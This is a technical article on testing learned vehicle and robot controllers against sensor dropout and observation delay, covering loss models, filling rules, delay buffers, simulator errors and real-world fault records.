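# Testing learned controllers against sensor dropout and observation delay

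## Controllers that act on past observations

A learned controller steers a vehicle or robot using a rule that a neural network has learned from data, such as recordings of human driving or trial runs in a simulator. Such controllers already steer cars in driver-assistance systems and keep humanoid robots upright outdoors. They need a steady supply of sensor readings, but a camera frame can fail to arrive, a radar can restart, or a busy computer can pass on a measurement late. To test a controller against these faults, engineers deliberately drop or delay readings and record how its driving or walking changes. Many of these controllers compute each command from a series of past readings, which makes testing harder because one fault can disturb commands well after the sensor has recovered.

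### The control loop and its faults

As an example, one car follows another on a motorway. Ten times a second, a sensor measures the gap between them and nothing else. A computer turns each reading into a command to accelerate or brake, and the car's response changes the gap that the sensor measures a tenth of a second later. Each cycle of measurement, command and response is one control step.

The rule that turns observations into commands is the policy. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, define a driving policy as a map from a history of observations and earlier actions to a probability distribution over the next action:

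π : h_T ↦ p(a_{T+1} | h_T), where h_T = ((o_1, a_1), …, (o_T, a_T))

Their observations *o* are camera images, and each action *a* is a desired turning curvature and acceleration. They stress that a policy's outputs influence its later observations, so small errors can build up until the car is in a situation its training never covered. A sensor fault works through the same loop, because the command it spoils changes the next gap the sensor measures.

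The definition includes a history because one observation seldom describes the whole situation. For example, a gap of 30 metres may be shrinking or growing. Researchers call this partial observability. The true state of the world determines what happens next, but the policy receives only an incomplete view of it. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) illustrates this with the video game Pong, where a single screen gives the ball's position but it takes successive screens, four in this case, to give its velocity as well.

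Dropout occurs when some or all of an observation's channels fail to reach the policy. The drop rate is the long-run share of observations that are missing, and an outage is an unbroken run of missing observations. Observation delay is the time between a measurement and its arrival at the policy. Both faults raise the age of the observation, which is the time since the sensor took the newest measurement the policy has. If every reading arrives 0.2 seconds late and three in a row then go missing, the age reaches 0.5 seconds. If the car is closing on the traffic ahead at 2 metres per second, the true gap is then one metre shorter than the newest reading. If the traffic has stopped and the car is closing at 25 metres per second, the gap is 12.5 metres shorter.

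A constant delay leaves the history of observations complete, so the policy can still work out a correct closing speed, though for an earlier moment. Dropout creates gaps in the history that the software has to fill. Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, a study of memory for robot arms, replace a missing observation with zeros. A zero can mislead the policy because, after the usual rescaling of inputs, it is also the value of an average reading. Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, therefore supply a mask with the zeros to show which channels are missing.

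Another common filler is the most recent value received, known as hold-last. This can distort the speeds implied by successive readings. Suppose the true gaps at four successive steps are 30.0, 29.8, 29.6 and 29.4 metres, a steady closing speed of 2 metres per second, and the third reading goes missing. With hold-last, the policy receives 30.0, 29.8, 29.8 and 29.4, which imply closing speeds of 2, 0 and 4 metres per second. One lost reading has produced two wrong speeds, the second at the step when the sensor is working again.

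### Three ways of using the past

The simplest history-dependent policy takes a stack of the last *k* observations as its input. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the game-playing network that Hausknecht and Stone started from, uses a stack of the last four screens. The network learns separate weights for each position in the stack, and older observations have no influence.

A recurrent policy receives one observation at a time and carries an internal memory from step to step. In the simpler of the two memories that Noronha and Liang built, the update is

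h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_o o_t + b)

where h_t is the memory after step *t*, o_t is the new observation, and the matrices W and the vector b come from training. The memory has no fixed horizon. An old observation fades at whatever pace the learned weights set.

The third design is a transformer reading a window. It keeps the last *k* observations, as a stack does, but at every step it computes from their contents how much weight each one should have. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that this lets a transformer pass over gaps and draw on whichever past readings are present, while a recurrent memory has to absorb every input in turn. (How the designs compare under test is a matter for the section on missing observations.)

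Windows of one or two seconds are common. The temporal model of Goff and colleagues, which runs in a real driver-assistance system, is a small transformer over the last two seconds of image features. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined the released code of an NVIDIA driving model and found that the model takes the four latest sets of camera images at 10 per second, plus 16 past positions of the car covering 1.6 seconds. Walking robots use similar windows. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a humanoid outdoors with a transformer over past body-sensor readings and actions, and the walking policy in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) has a window of 16 time steps.

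### What a history adds and what it costs

A history of observations supplies velocities, as in Pong, and preserves information that the sensors can no longer pick up, such as the presence of a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a parked van. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) describes a robot arm that detects an off-centre mass while lifting an object. This information is useful for the next grasp, after the arm has put the object down, but a policy with a short window has lost it by then. Lengthening the window does not always help, because with limited training data the policy may learn accidental correlations in the longer history that fail once it acts on its own. During an outage, the policy has only past information to work from. The car follower, for example, can in principle estimate the present gap from the last few gaps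 and its own braking commands.

The same mechanism also retains faulty observations. With a window of 16 observations at 10 per second, a single faulty observation stays in the input for 16 steps. The sensor works normally for the last 15 of those steps, or 1.5 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres.

The effect of a stale observation depends on its position in the history window. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tested this on a simulated robot arm with a drawer task. Their controller also reads a short history of images, but it is a planner rather than a directly trained policy. It predicts the outcomes of many candidate action sequences and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. Lee and Zhang took three successive observations and replaced either the latest or an earlier one with its predecessor. Both replacements distorted the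 planner's internal representation by almost the same amount. But the action sequence that ranked first on intact inputs fell to a median rank of 19 out of 300 when the latest image was stale. Its median rank stayed at 1 when an earlier image was stale, although it lost first place in 22 of the 50 tasks.

Lee and Zhang also dropped frames at random with a probability of 40%. Dropped frames entered the planner's history in 46 of the 50 tasks, but the latest frame was missing in only 21. A tester who checked only whether the current image had arrived would have missed about half of the affected tasks. Lee and Zhang then restored only the newest image in histories where every image was delayed. The decision moved towards the one made on clean inputs in 7 of 10 pairs, but the median distance between the chosen first action and the clean one shrank by only 17%. The sample is small, and none of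 the differences in task success in the main experiment was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this is evidence that the planner's decisions changed, but not that more tasks failed.

In a recurrent memory, the contamination has no fixed end. The simplest case is a linear memory that multiplies its old content by a factor λ at each step, so an error that enters once shrinks to λ^n of its original size after *n* steps. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues list 0.9 and 0.999 as the bounds on λ for one of their recurrent networks. The error halves in about 7 steps at 0.9 and about 690 steps at 0.999, which is more than a minute at 10 observations a second. Real networks can do better because many contain learned gates that shut out an input, but a gate works only if bad inputs can be distinguished from good ones, and a frozen camera image under hold-last looks like a good one.

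A history can do harm even when every entry in it is accurate. *MOON* (2026) studied robots that navigate by spoken-style instructions and camera images. After a robot had strayed from its route, the deficit in success was 13.2 percentage points with its full history and 12.5 points with a history from a different scene, so its own history was no more useful at that stage than an irrelevant one. While the robot was on its route, the same swap lowered success by 6 to 20 points, depending on the policy. The seconds after a fault therefore deserve as much attention in testing as the fault itself, because by then the history may also contain the policy's own poor reactions.

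### How often a window is complete

Suppose each observation goes missing independently with probability *p*. Then a window of *k* consecutive observations has none missing with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Window length *k* | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 41% | 6% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 44% | 3% | 0.002% |

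A drop rate of 5% is mild for a policy that reads only the current observation, but a policy with a 16-step window receives an incomplete input at more than half of its steps. At a drop rate of 20%, almost all of its inputs are incomplete. If its training data had no gaps, nearly every input in such a test is of a kind it has never processed.

The calculation depends heavily on the losses being independent. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% drop rate means 50 missing observations. If they are spread evenly, one every 20 steps, 800 of the 1,000 windows have a gap, but the age of the observation never exceeds a tenth of a second. If they all fall in a single outage, they affect only 65 windows, but the car drives for five seconds without new information. The drop rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how severe a test was, which is why the random process behind the losses needs its own section.

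### The flickering-screen experiment of 2015

In an early and influential experiment with video games, Hausknecht and Stone tested whether a recurrent memory could replace a stack of screens. Ordinary Atari games were unsuitable because, among the 49 they examined, they found none that remained partially observable to a player given the last four screens, so they made the games harder. In their Flickering Pong, each screen had a probability of one half of being fully blank and was otherwise fully visible.

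Hausknecht and Stone trained three networks on this game: a four-screen stack, a ten-screen stack, and a recurrent network that received one screen at a time and learned over spans of ten steps. The recurrent network reached an average score of 12.1 out of a maximum of 21, while the ten-screen stack scored −9.9. By the formula above, a window of ten screens is complete about once in a thousand steps at this drop rate, so the stack had almost no complete inputs to learn from. They also compared the recurrent network's internal activity during blank screens with its activity on the same game unobscured. The activity during blank screens lay roughly midway between the activity for the true current screen and that for the last visible one, so the network was inferring part of the missing screen.

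They then changed the blanking rate at test time without retraining. As more screens became visible, the recurrent network kept improving, while the ten-screen stack peaked close to the rate it had trained on and then got worse. A policy can be fitted so closely to one level of fault that better sensing harms it, and a test at a single level would not reveal this. They also ran the reverse test on nine games, using policies trained on full screens. Both kinds of policy lost much of their score, but the recurrent ones kept more of it at every level of blanking.

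Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from recurrence across ten flickering games. On Beam Rider, the frame-stacking network scored 1,686 and the recurrent network scored 618. The fault was also easy to recognise, because a black screen looks like nothing else in Pong and so shows the controller that an observation is missing. Other papers still adopted the method, including *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017).

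### What a tester has to decide

Unlike a game score, a claim that the car follower "tolerates 20% dropout" means almost nothing unless the tester specifies which faults the test contained. Single lost readings, a one-second outage, a missing speed channel and a constant delay are different faults, and the result also depends on what the software substituted for missing readings. Fault levels should range from zero to beyond what the car is likely to meet, because the 2015 results give no reason to expect performance to change smoothly, or even in the expected direction, between two tested levels.

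The tester must also choose a criterion before the runs. For this car, minimum gap is a better choice than mean following distance, because an average score can stay high while a few runs end in a collision. The evidence needed depends on the claim. A modest comparison in simulation may be enough to show that a new policy handles lost readings better than the old one. To claim that the car can safely keep driving through a one-second outage, instead of handing over to a fallback such as a controlled stop, the tester must also show that the simulated outages resemble those of the real sensor and that there were enough runs to expose rare failures.

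## Simulating missing and late observations

A fault simulator is software that sits between a simulated sensor and the policy. At every control step, it determines whether the latest reading gets through, how late it arrives, and what the policy receives if no reading has arrived. To build one, a tester chooses a random process for the faults and a rule for filling in missing readings, writes the code, and checks that it produces the intended faults.

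### Losses with and without persistence

The simplest process drops each reading independently with probability *p*. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used this process in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* to train and test policies for simulated robots and video games, at drop rates of up to 90%. An outage continues at each step with probability *p*, so its mean length is 1/(1 − p) steps, which is 1.05 steps at a drop rate of 5% and 10 steps at 90%. Independent losses therefore produce long outages only when most observations are missing.

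Many real outages have a cause that lasts, such as a radar that is restarting. The usual way to simulate this is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. In the two-state version, which communications engineers call the Gilbert-Elliott model, the sensor is either working or failed. A working sensor fails at the next step with probability *f*, and a failed one recovers with probability *r*. In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance, so (1 − L)f = Lr, where *L* is the drop rate. With *B* for the mean outage in steps, this gives

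L = f/(f + r), B = 1/r

A tester usually wants to set the drop rate and the mean outage and needs the formulas the other way round. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, gives them for a testbed that imitates mobile networks:

r = 1/B, f = Lr/(1 − L)

The quantity λ = 1 − (f + r) is the correlation between the sensor's status at one step and its status at the next. When λ is positive, missing readings cluster. *A Neural Vocoder Based Packet Loss Concealment Algorithm* (2022), a paper on repairing gaps in transmitted speech, notes that the chain reduces to independent losses when λ is zero. When λ is negative, a missing reading makes the next one more likely to arrive.

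The same paper uses a more general version, in which a sensor loses a share P_G of its readings in the good state and P_B in the bad one. The drop rate is then

L = (f·P_B + r·P_G)/(f + r)

This suits a loose connector that lets some readings through. But the mean outage is no longer 1/r, because readings that arrive during the bad state split it into shorter outages. If the bad state lasts 20 steps on average and loses half of its readings, and the good state loses none, the mean outage is about 1.9 steps.

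Another limitation is that the chance of recovery stays the same however long an outage has lasted, so outage lengths follow a geometric distribution. A radar that always takes three seconds to restart does not behave like this. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) describes the Fritchman model, which has several failed states and so allows other distributions of outage length. To simulate the radar at 10 steps a second, a tester could have the sensor pass through 30 failed states in sequence, one per step, so that every outage lasts exactly three seconds.

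Engineers disagree about how realistic the two-state models are. The speech paper cites earlier work that found both independent losses and a simple two-state chain unsuitable for many real situations. *DFTS2* (2021), a simulator for neural-network data sent over unreliable networks, relies on the Gilbert-Elliott model because others had found that it captured losses on the Internet adequately. Both judgements concern network packets, and a camera or radar may behave differently. DFTS2 can also replay recorded losses. Replay avoids the need for a model but confines the test to outages that someone has already recorded. (How to estimate *f* and *r* from such records is a matter for the next section.)

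### A drop rate of 5% in two versions

The car follower from the previous section takes 10 readings a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a 5% drop rate, it loses 1,800 readings an hour under either process.

If each observation is lost independently with probability p = 0.05, an outage of five or more steps begins at a given step with probability (1 − p)p⁵ = 0.95 × 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. At 36,000 steps an hour, such an outage occurs on average once in about 94 hours of driving.

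For the Markov version, suppose the mean outage lasts 20 steps, or two seconds. Then r = 1/20 = 0.05 and f = 0.05 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0026. Outages begin at a rate of (1 − L)f = 0.0025 per step, or 90 an hour. An outage lasts at least *n* steps with probability (1 − r)^(n−1). For 50 steps this is 0.95⁴⁹, or 8%, so about 7 of the 90 outages last five seconds or more.

| At 10 readings a second and a 5% drop rate | Independent losses | Markov process |
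|---|---|---|
| Outages per hour | 1,710 | 90 |
| Mean outage | 1.05 steps | 20 steps |
| Outages of 5 steps or more | 1 in 94 hours | 73 an hour |
| Outages of 50 steps or more | practically never | 7 an hour |
| Mean age under hold-last, all steps | 0.05 steps | 1 step |
| Mean age under hold-last, missing steps only | 1.05 steps | 20 steps |

If readings arrive without delay, the observation is at least *k* steps old exactly when the last *k* readings are all missing. The mean age is the sum of the probabilities of this for *k* = 1, 2, 3, and so on. That sum is L + L(1 − r) + L(1 − r)² + …, which equals L/r, or the drop rate times the mean outage.

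A mean age of one step, or a tenth of a second, can hide long delays because it averages over the 95% of steps at which the reading is fresh and the 5% at which it is two seconds old on average. A car closing on stopped traffic at 25 metres per second travels 50 metres in two seconds. To get seven five-second outages an hour from independent losses, a tester would have to raise the drop rate to about 88%. At that rate, hardly any input to the policy would be normal, and the test would no longer represent a sensor that works well most of the time.

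Short test runs distort these figures. The standard tasks in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for training reinforcement-learning policies and testing them under disturbances, last 50 to 1,000 steps. If the sensor is working at the start of every run, the Markov process above loses only 3.2% of the readings in 50-step runs, because few outages have time to begin. Starting each run in the failed state with probability *L* corrects the average, but losses still vary between runs, and about 7% of 1,000-step runs contain no fault. Testers should therefore report the actual losses as well as the drop rate they set.

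### Channels that fail together

Several sensors may share a power line, a cable or a computer, and when the shared part fails they all go silent. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues simulate this with two layers of Markov chains. Each sensor has a chain of its own, and each group of sensors has another. A reading gets through only if both the sensor and its group are working. If the layers are independent, the share of readings that get through is

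π = r_s/(f_s + r_s) × r_g/(f_g + r_g)

where *s* stands for the sensor and *g* for the group. In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, sensors failed with probability 1% and groups with probability 55%, and both recovered with probability 90%. This gives π = 0.989 × 0.621 = 0.61, so 39% of the readings were missing. The paper's own figure of 60% is described there as an effective recovery rate, but it corresponds to the share of readings present, and a reader could easily take it for the drop rate.

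Dropping channels in groups greatly increases the chance that all of them will be missing at once. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues divided the channels into three groups. If the groups fail independently, all channels are missing at about one step in 18. If each of 17 channels instead failed independently at the same drop rate, this would happen at about one step in 10 million.

The outages in these experiments were very short, however. A failed group had a 90% chance of recovering at the next step, so the mean outage was about 1.1 steps. Independent losses at the same drop rate would have lasted 1.6 steps on average. The failure and recovery probabilities of a group add up to 1.45, so λ is negative and a failed group was more likely to work at the next step than a working group was to keep working. The paper presents its subject as persistent sensor failure, which the model can produce at other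 settings but not at the ones used here.

To simulate long outages with two layers, a tester also needs the right formula for their length. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues approximate the combined recovery probability by the product r_s·r_g. This works when both values are close to 1. It fails when recovery is slow, because a reading is usually missing on account of one layer and only that layer has to recover. The exact mean outage is

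B = (1 − π)/(π·f_c), where f_c = 1 − (1 − f_s)(1 − f_g)

With f = 0.001 and r = 0.05 in both layers, the product gives a mean outage of 400 steps, while the exact formula gives 20.

In all these processes, the losses do not depend on the traffic. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (Wang, He and Tan, 2019) also allows the chance of a loss to depend on the readings that did arrive and on the latest command. Its highest "missing ratio", 30%, is the upper limit of that chance. By the paper's formula, the chance varied between 16% and 30%, so the drop rate was somewhere in that range.

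Even this wider class leaves out the most dangerous case for the car follower, in which the chance of losing the gap reading depends on the gap itself. For example, a sensor may lose the car ahead when that car is very close. Readings are then lost when they matter most, and a 1% drop rate may do more damage than a 10% rate spread at random. A simulator can reproduce this because it has the true gap, for example by multiplying *f* by ten whenever the gap is below 10 metres.

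### Readings that arrive late

A fixed delay holds back every reading by the same amount of time. The effect of a random delay depends on how often the simulator draws a new value. If it draws one at the start of each run, the delay is constant within a run and varies only between runs. If it draws one for every reading, the readings arrive at uneven intervals, and a later reading can arrive before an earlier one.

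A reading overtakes the one before it when the earlier reading's delay is longer by more than the interval between them. Suppose the car follower measures gaps of 30.0, 29.8 and 29.6 metres at intervals of a tenth of a second, and the readings take 0.02, 0.15 and 0.02 seconds to arrive. The third reading arrives before the second. Software that stores readings in order of arrival passes 30.0, 29.6 and 29.8 to the policy. Judging by the last two, the gap appears to be widening at 2 metres per second, although it is shrinking at that speed. The tester has to copy how the real software handles the late reading. It may discard the reading, insert it in timestamp order, or treat it as new.

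Losses can also become delays, and vice versa. If a network resends a lost packet until it gets through, and each attempt fails with probability *p*, the reading arrives late by p/(1 − p) attempts on average. Hu and colleagues used this conversion to include a method designed for delays in a comparison on missing frames. Conversely, *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) counts a packet as lost if it doesn't arrive before a deadline. This is often accurate for a policy that reads only the latest observation. A history-dependent policy may still benefit from a reading that arrives too late for the current command, because the reading fills a gap in the record that the policy uses to infer speeds.

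### What the policy receives instead

The rule for filling in missing observations is part of the system under test. If the car's software repeats the last value, filling the gaps with zeros tests a different system.

Replacing missing readings with zeros can mislead a policy because zero is often a valid reading. A car that follows at a steady distance has a closing speed of zero, so the policy cannot distinguish a lost speed reading from perfect following. The meaning of a zero also depends on whether the simulator inserts it before or after normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the gap has a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 10. A zero inserted after normalisation represents a gap of 30 metres, so the policy may fail to brake for a car that is much closer. A zero inserted before normalisation becomes (0 − 30)/10 =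 −3, which represents a gap of zero metres, so the policy may brake hard on an open road. Two testers could therefore both report "zero filling at 5%" and observe opposite errors because they inserted the zeros at different points.

Zeros written before normalisation can also distort intact readings if the software includes them when computing the mean and standard deviation. At a drop rate of 40%, the mean in this example falls to 18 metres and the standard deviation rises to 16.6. A true gap of 20 metres, which should be one standard deviation below average, then appears slightly above average.

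**Hold-last.** Hu and colleagues write this rule as

ŝ_t = d_t·ŝ_{t−1} + (1 − d_t)·s_t

where s_t is the true observation, ŝ_t is what the policy receives, and d_t is 1 if the frame is missing and 0 otherwise. The values are always plausible, which is an advantage during a short outage and a danger during a long one. The formula also needs a starting value. In preparing their training data, Hu and colleagues never dropped the first frame of a run. A tester who does the same never examines a start with a dead sensor.

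With an **explicit flag**, the policy receives a filler value and an additional input that marks the channel as missing. Wang and colleagues define a symbol for a missing value that is distinct from every number. A neural network accepts only numbers, so in practice the symbol becomes an additional input of 0 or 1 for each channel, as in the masks of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues. Hu and colleagues give their policy the number of steps since the last frame arrived, which also distinguishes a brief gap from a long one. They found that this count worked better than leaving the policy to infer the gap from an old timestamp. A policy trained without flags has no inputs for them, so this option usually requires new training.

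The software can estimate the missing value. If the last gap was 29.8 metres and was shrinking at 2 metres per second, the estimate one step later is 29.6 metres. This is accurate as long as both cars keep their speed. If the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just as the outage begins, the estimated gap is 3 metres too long after one second and 12 metres too long after two.

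Wang and colleagues use a learned model for the prediction and keep track of its uncertainty. With a single channel, their update is

μ = μ̃ + F(x − μ̃), F = Σ̃/(Σ̃ + σ²)

where μ̃ is the predicted value, Σ̃ is the variance of the prediction, *x* is the reading, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. When the reading is missing, *F* is zero and the prediction stands uncorrected. The policy receives the variance as well as the estimate, so it can in principle act more cautiously as the uncertainty grows. The calculation took an average of 5.1 seconds per run, against 2.7 seconds for three simpler methods. On a real vehicle, a slow estimator would add a delay of its own, and the test should include it.

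**A shortened history.** A policy that accepts windows of varying length can receive only the readings that arrived, but it then needs their timestamps. If the third of the four gaps 30.0, 29.8, 29.6 and 29.4 metres is missing, the remaining three give closing speeds of 2 and 4 metres per second if treated as consecutive readings. With timestamps, both speeds are correctly calculated as 2. A transformer can take a shortened history, but a policy that needs a fixed-size stack cannot.

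### A delay buffer in code

The following pseudocode covers one control step. It stores each reading with its measurement and arrival times, and it treats observation delay, action delay and a varying control period as separate operations.

```
at the start of a run:
    in_transit = empty
    history    = [first reading, taken at time 0]
    commands   = [initial command] repeated action_delay times

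at each control step, at time now:
    # dropout and observation delay
    if the fault process lets the reading through:
        add (taken = now, arrives = now + draw_delay(), value = reading)
            to in_transit
    move every item with arrives <= now from in_transit to history
    sort history by taken

    # filling rule and policy
    command = policy(fill(history, now))

    # action delay, in whole control steps
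    append command to commands
    executed = remove first item of commands

    # varying control period
    period = normal_period + draw_extra_time()
    apply executed for round(period / physics_step) physics steps
    now = now + period
```

Sorting readings by measurement time restores the correct order when a newer reading arrives before an older one. To imitate software that stores readings in the order they arrive, the tester sorts by arrival time instead. The action buffer returns the command from the specified number of steps earlier, or the latest command if the delay is zero.

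Separating the three faults is useful because they have different causes and effects. A slow camera delays observations, which can then arrive out of order. A slow actuator or an overloaded connection to the brakes delays commands, and the previous command stays in effect until the new one arrives. An overloaded computer lengthens the control step. At 10 steps a second, a 16-step window normally covers 1.6 seconds, but it covers 1.9 seconds if each step takes 20 milliseconds longer. A policy that infers speeds from the differences between steps will then overestimate those speeds.

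Chen and colleagues also simulate observation delay, action delay and variation in the control period separately. They delay observations by looking up a timestamped history and interpolating between entries, and they delay actions with a buffer measured in whole control steps. To vary the control period, they add a random time to each step, drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean changes from run to run. In one of their test settings, the mean is between 2.5 and 20 milliseconds. They list no operator for missing observations, so a tester who uses their library has to add the line of code for dropout.

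*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which can delay observations, actions and rewards and simulate stuck and dropped sensors. Its developers chose mild versions of these and other disturbances, including noise and altered physical properties. Each left performance close to its best when applied alone, but performance fell drastically when all were applied at once. The result does not show how much the sensor faults contributed, but it is a good reason to test faults in combination after testing them one by one.

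### Errors in the simulator and how they show

Bouazizi examined NetEm, a widely used Linux network emulator, and the software that set its parameters, and found three errors that change the amount of injected fault without warning.

The software passed the desired loss rate to the Gilbert-Elliott model as the failure probability *f*. With *f* = 1% and a recovery probability *r* of 35%, a setting labelled 1% loss implies 2.78% loss; the correct value of *f* would have been 0.35%. Bouazizi also warns against setting *r* to zero in the hope of getting independent losses, because the first failure would then never end.

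Another option, which simulates correlated random losses, had the opposite effect. At a nominal loss rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 25%, the algorithm produced no losses in 10 million draws, compared with 10,074 when the correlation was zero. At a nominal 5% and a correlation of 15%, the actual rate was 0.71%. Any policy would appear highly tolerant of losses in such a test.

The third problem was delaying each packet by a random amount, which put 53% to 66% of packets out of order in tests that Bouazizi cites. Those packets came in bursts of eight, so the gaps between them were much shorter than the variation in delay. At the same settings, single readings a tenth of a second apart would seldom arrive out of order, but the packets that make up one camera image could. The tester can detect all three errors by logging whether and when each reading arrives, then comparing the drop rate,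 mean outage, longest outage and order of arrival with the intended values.

Other mistakes occur in the buffer:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The delay is one step too long or too short | A delay of zero changes the results, or a delay of one step does not |
| Readings stay in the buffer when a new run begins | The first steps of a run contain values from the end of the previous one |
| The action buffer starts with zeros instead of a sensible command | A walking robot falls in the first few steps of every run |
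| All random events share one stream of random numbers | A change in the drop rate also changes the traffic or the sensor noise |

A leak of fresh data is a more misleading error because it makes the policy look better than it is. Interpolating between stored readings can cause such a leak. On a simulated hopping robot with a control step of 8 milliseconds, Chen and colleagues tested delays that included ranges of 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 milliseconds. If the history holds one entry per control step, an interpolated lookup 4 milliseconds back returns the average of the newest reading and the one before, even though the newest reading should not have arrived yet. This does little harm while a joint moves smoothly, because the average is close to the true position 4 milliseconds ago. But if the robot's foot has struck the ground in the last 4 milliseconds, the sudden change in speed enters the policy's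 input too early. A typical sign of the leak is that delays shorter than one control step barely reduce performance. The buffer above avoids the leak by releasing a reading only after it has arrived, so at a delay of 4 milliseconds the policy receives a reading that is 8 milliseconds old.

Fresh data can also reach the controller through another input. A tester may drop the gap reading but forget that another input contains the closing speed, or that the simulator passes the controller a reward computed from the true gap. Hu and colleagues trained a policy that takes the reward still to be earned as an input, so they froze that value together with the frame.

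To test for leaks, the tester drops every channel after the first reading and runs the simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the car ahead braking and once with it keeping its speed. If the two series of commands differ at all, current information is reaching the policy. Good performance at a drop rate of 100% is not enough to show a leak, because some tasks are repetitive enough to continue blind. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a simulated running robot kept up its gait for more than 24 frames with only the initial observation.

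A recurrent policy can also have the opposite problem and lose information it should have kept. Simulators normally clear the policy's memory at the end of a run, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues clear it only then. If the code treats a missing observation as the end of a run, it also erases everything the policy had gathered before the fault. Testers can recognise this error because one lost reading does about as much damage as a long outage, and the policy then behaves much as it does in the first steps of a run. However, if the real software restarts the policy after a sensor failure, the cleared memory is part of the fault and the test should include it.

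The last common error is to assume perfect fault detection. The masks of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues and the step counts of Hu and colleagues come straight from the process that generates the faults, so they are always correct and never late. A real system has to detect missing data itself. In *DFTS2* the receiver does this from the packets' sequence numbers, but a gap shows only when a later packet arrives. Until then, software can only wait for a set time and assume a loss, and it cannot tell a lost reading from a late one. A stuck sensor is even harder to detect, because it keeps sending values with new sequence numbers. To measure how much a result depends on perfect detection, a tester can repeat the runs with flags that come a few steps late, miss some faults and occasionally mark a good reading as missing. If the policy's tolerance largely disappears, the original result applies only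 to a system whose detector never fails.

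## What records of real sensor faults show

Only records of real faults can show whether a vehicle is likely to encounter the faults a simulator can produce on demand, such as a 5% drop rate or a five-second outage. A usable record contains the number of faults, the hours or miles of operation in which they occurred (the exposure), and a definition of a fault, but public records seldom contain all three.

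### What disengagement reports leave out

The best-known public record comes from California. Companies that test automated cars there must report each year how often the cars left automated mode (a "disengagement") because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) analysed the reports for 2014 to 2017, which cover 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements, or one every 210 miles on average.

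The exposure is well documented, but a disengagement is not a sensor fault. California sets no categories for the causes of disengagements, so researchers have created their own. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites one such analysis, which attributed 26% of disengagements to hardware and software and 21% to perception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a wrong route can result from a planning error or from bad sensor data, and the reports do not show which. The disengagement rate may also fall simply because drivers come to trust the car. The reports also omit any half-second gap in sensor data that the car gets through without a takeover.

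*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on camera, lidar and radar faults and found that public datasets of adverse driving mostly cover weather, with few hardware, calibration or software faults. Counts of interruptions to these sensors per hour of driving are hard to find. Manufacturers' reliability figures are a poor substitute because they usually count devices that need repair, while a sensor that restarts and then works normally also affects a policy.

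### Gaps and delays measured in vehicles

A camera's frame interval varies even when nothing is broken. Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, measured the front camera of a model car. At a nominal 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, the actual interval ranged from 20 to 45 milliseconds. If a tester divides the log into 33-millisecond steps and counts every step without a new frame as a loss, the log will show false dropouts. If the tester counts a loss only after 50 milliseconds without a frame, it will show none.

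*Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) describes a much more serious loss on a full-size race car. The car had three lidars, each scanning 20 times a second, and software that combined their scans before passing them to an object detector. During a qualifying run, with the computer under full load, the software frequently dropped scans, although the lidars were scanning normally throughout. The detector received fewer than five combined scans a second, and the interval between them often exceeded half a second, when it should have been 50 milliseconds.

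A test that drops each lidar's scans independently at random would miss this shared cause and the way combining scans compounds the losses. If a combined scan needs all three lidars and each independently loses 37% of its scans, only 0.63³, or 25%, of the combined scans are complete. Some cameras on the same run delivered less than one frame a second because of wrong network settings. This single run shows how such a fault behaves, but not how often one occurs.

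The most useful record of how faults cluster in time comes from a test fleet of the company Pony.ai. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports on over 200 hours and 2,000 miles of data, collected in three months. The lidar produced a scan every 100 milliseconds, and a scan that took longer than that to process counted as a timeout. Timeouts came either a few at a time or in runs of more than 100 scans (over ten seconds). Independent faults could not produce this pattern, and neither could the previous section's two-state model, in which the longer a run is, the rarer it is.

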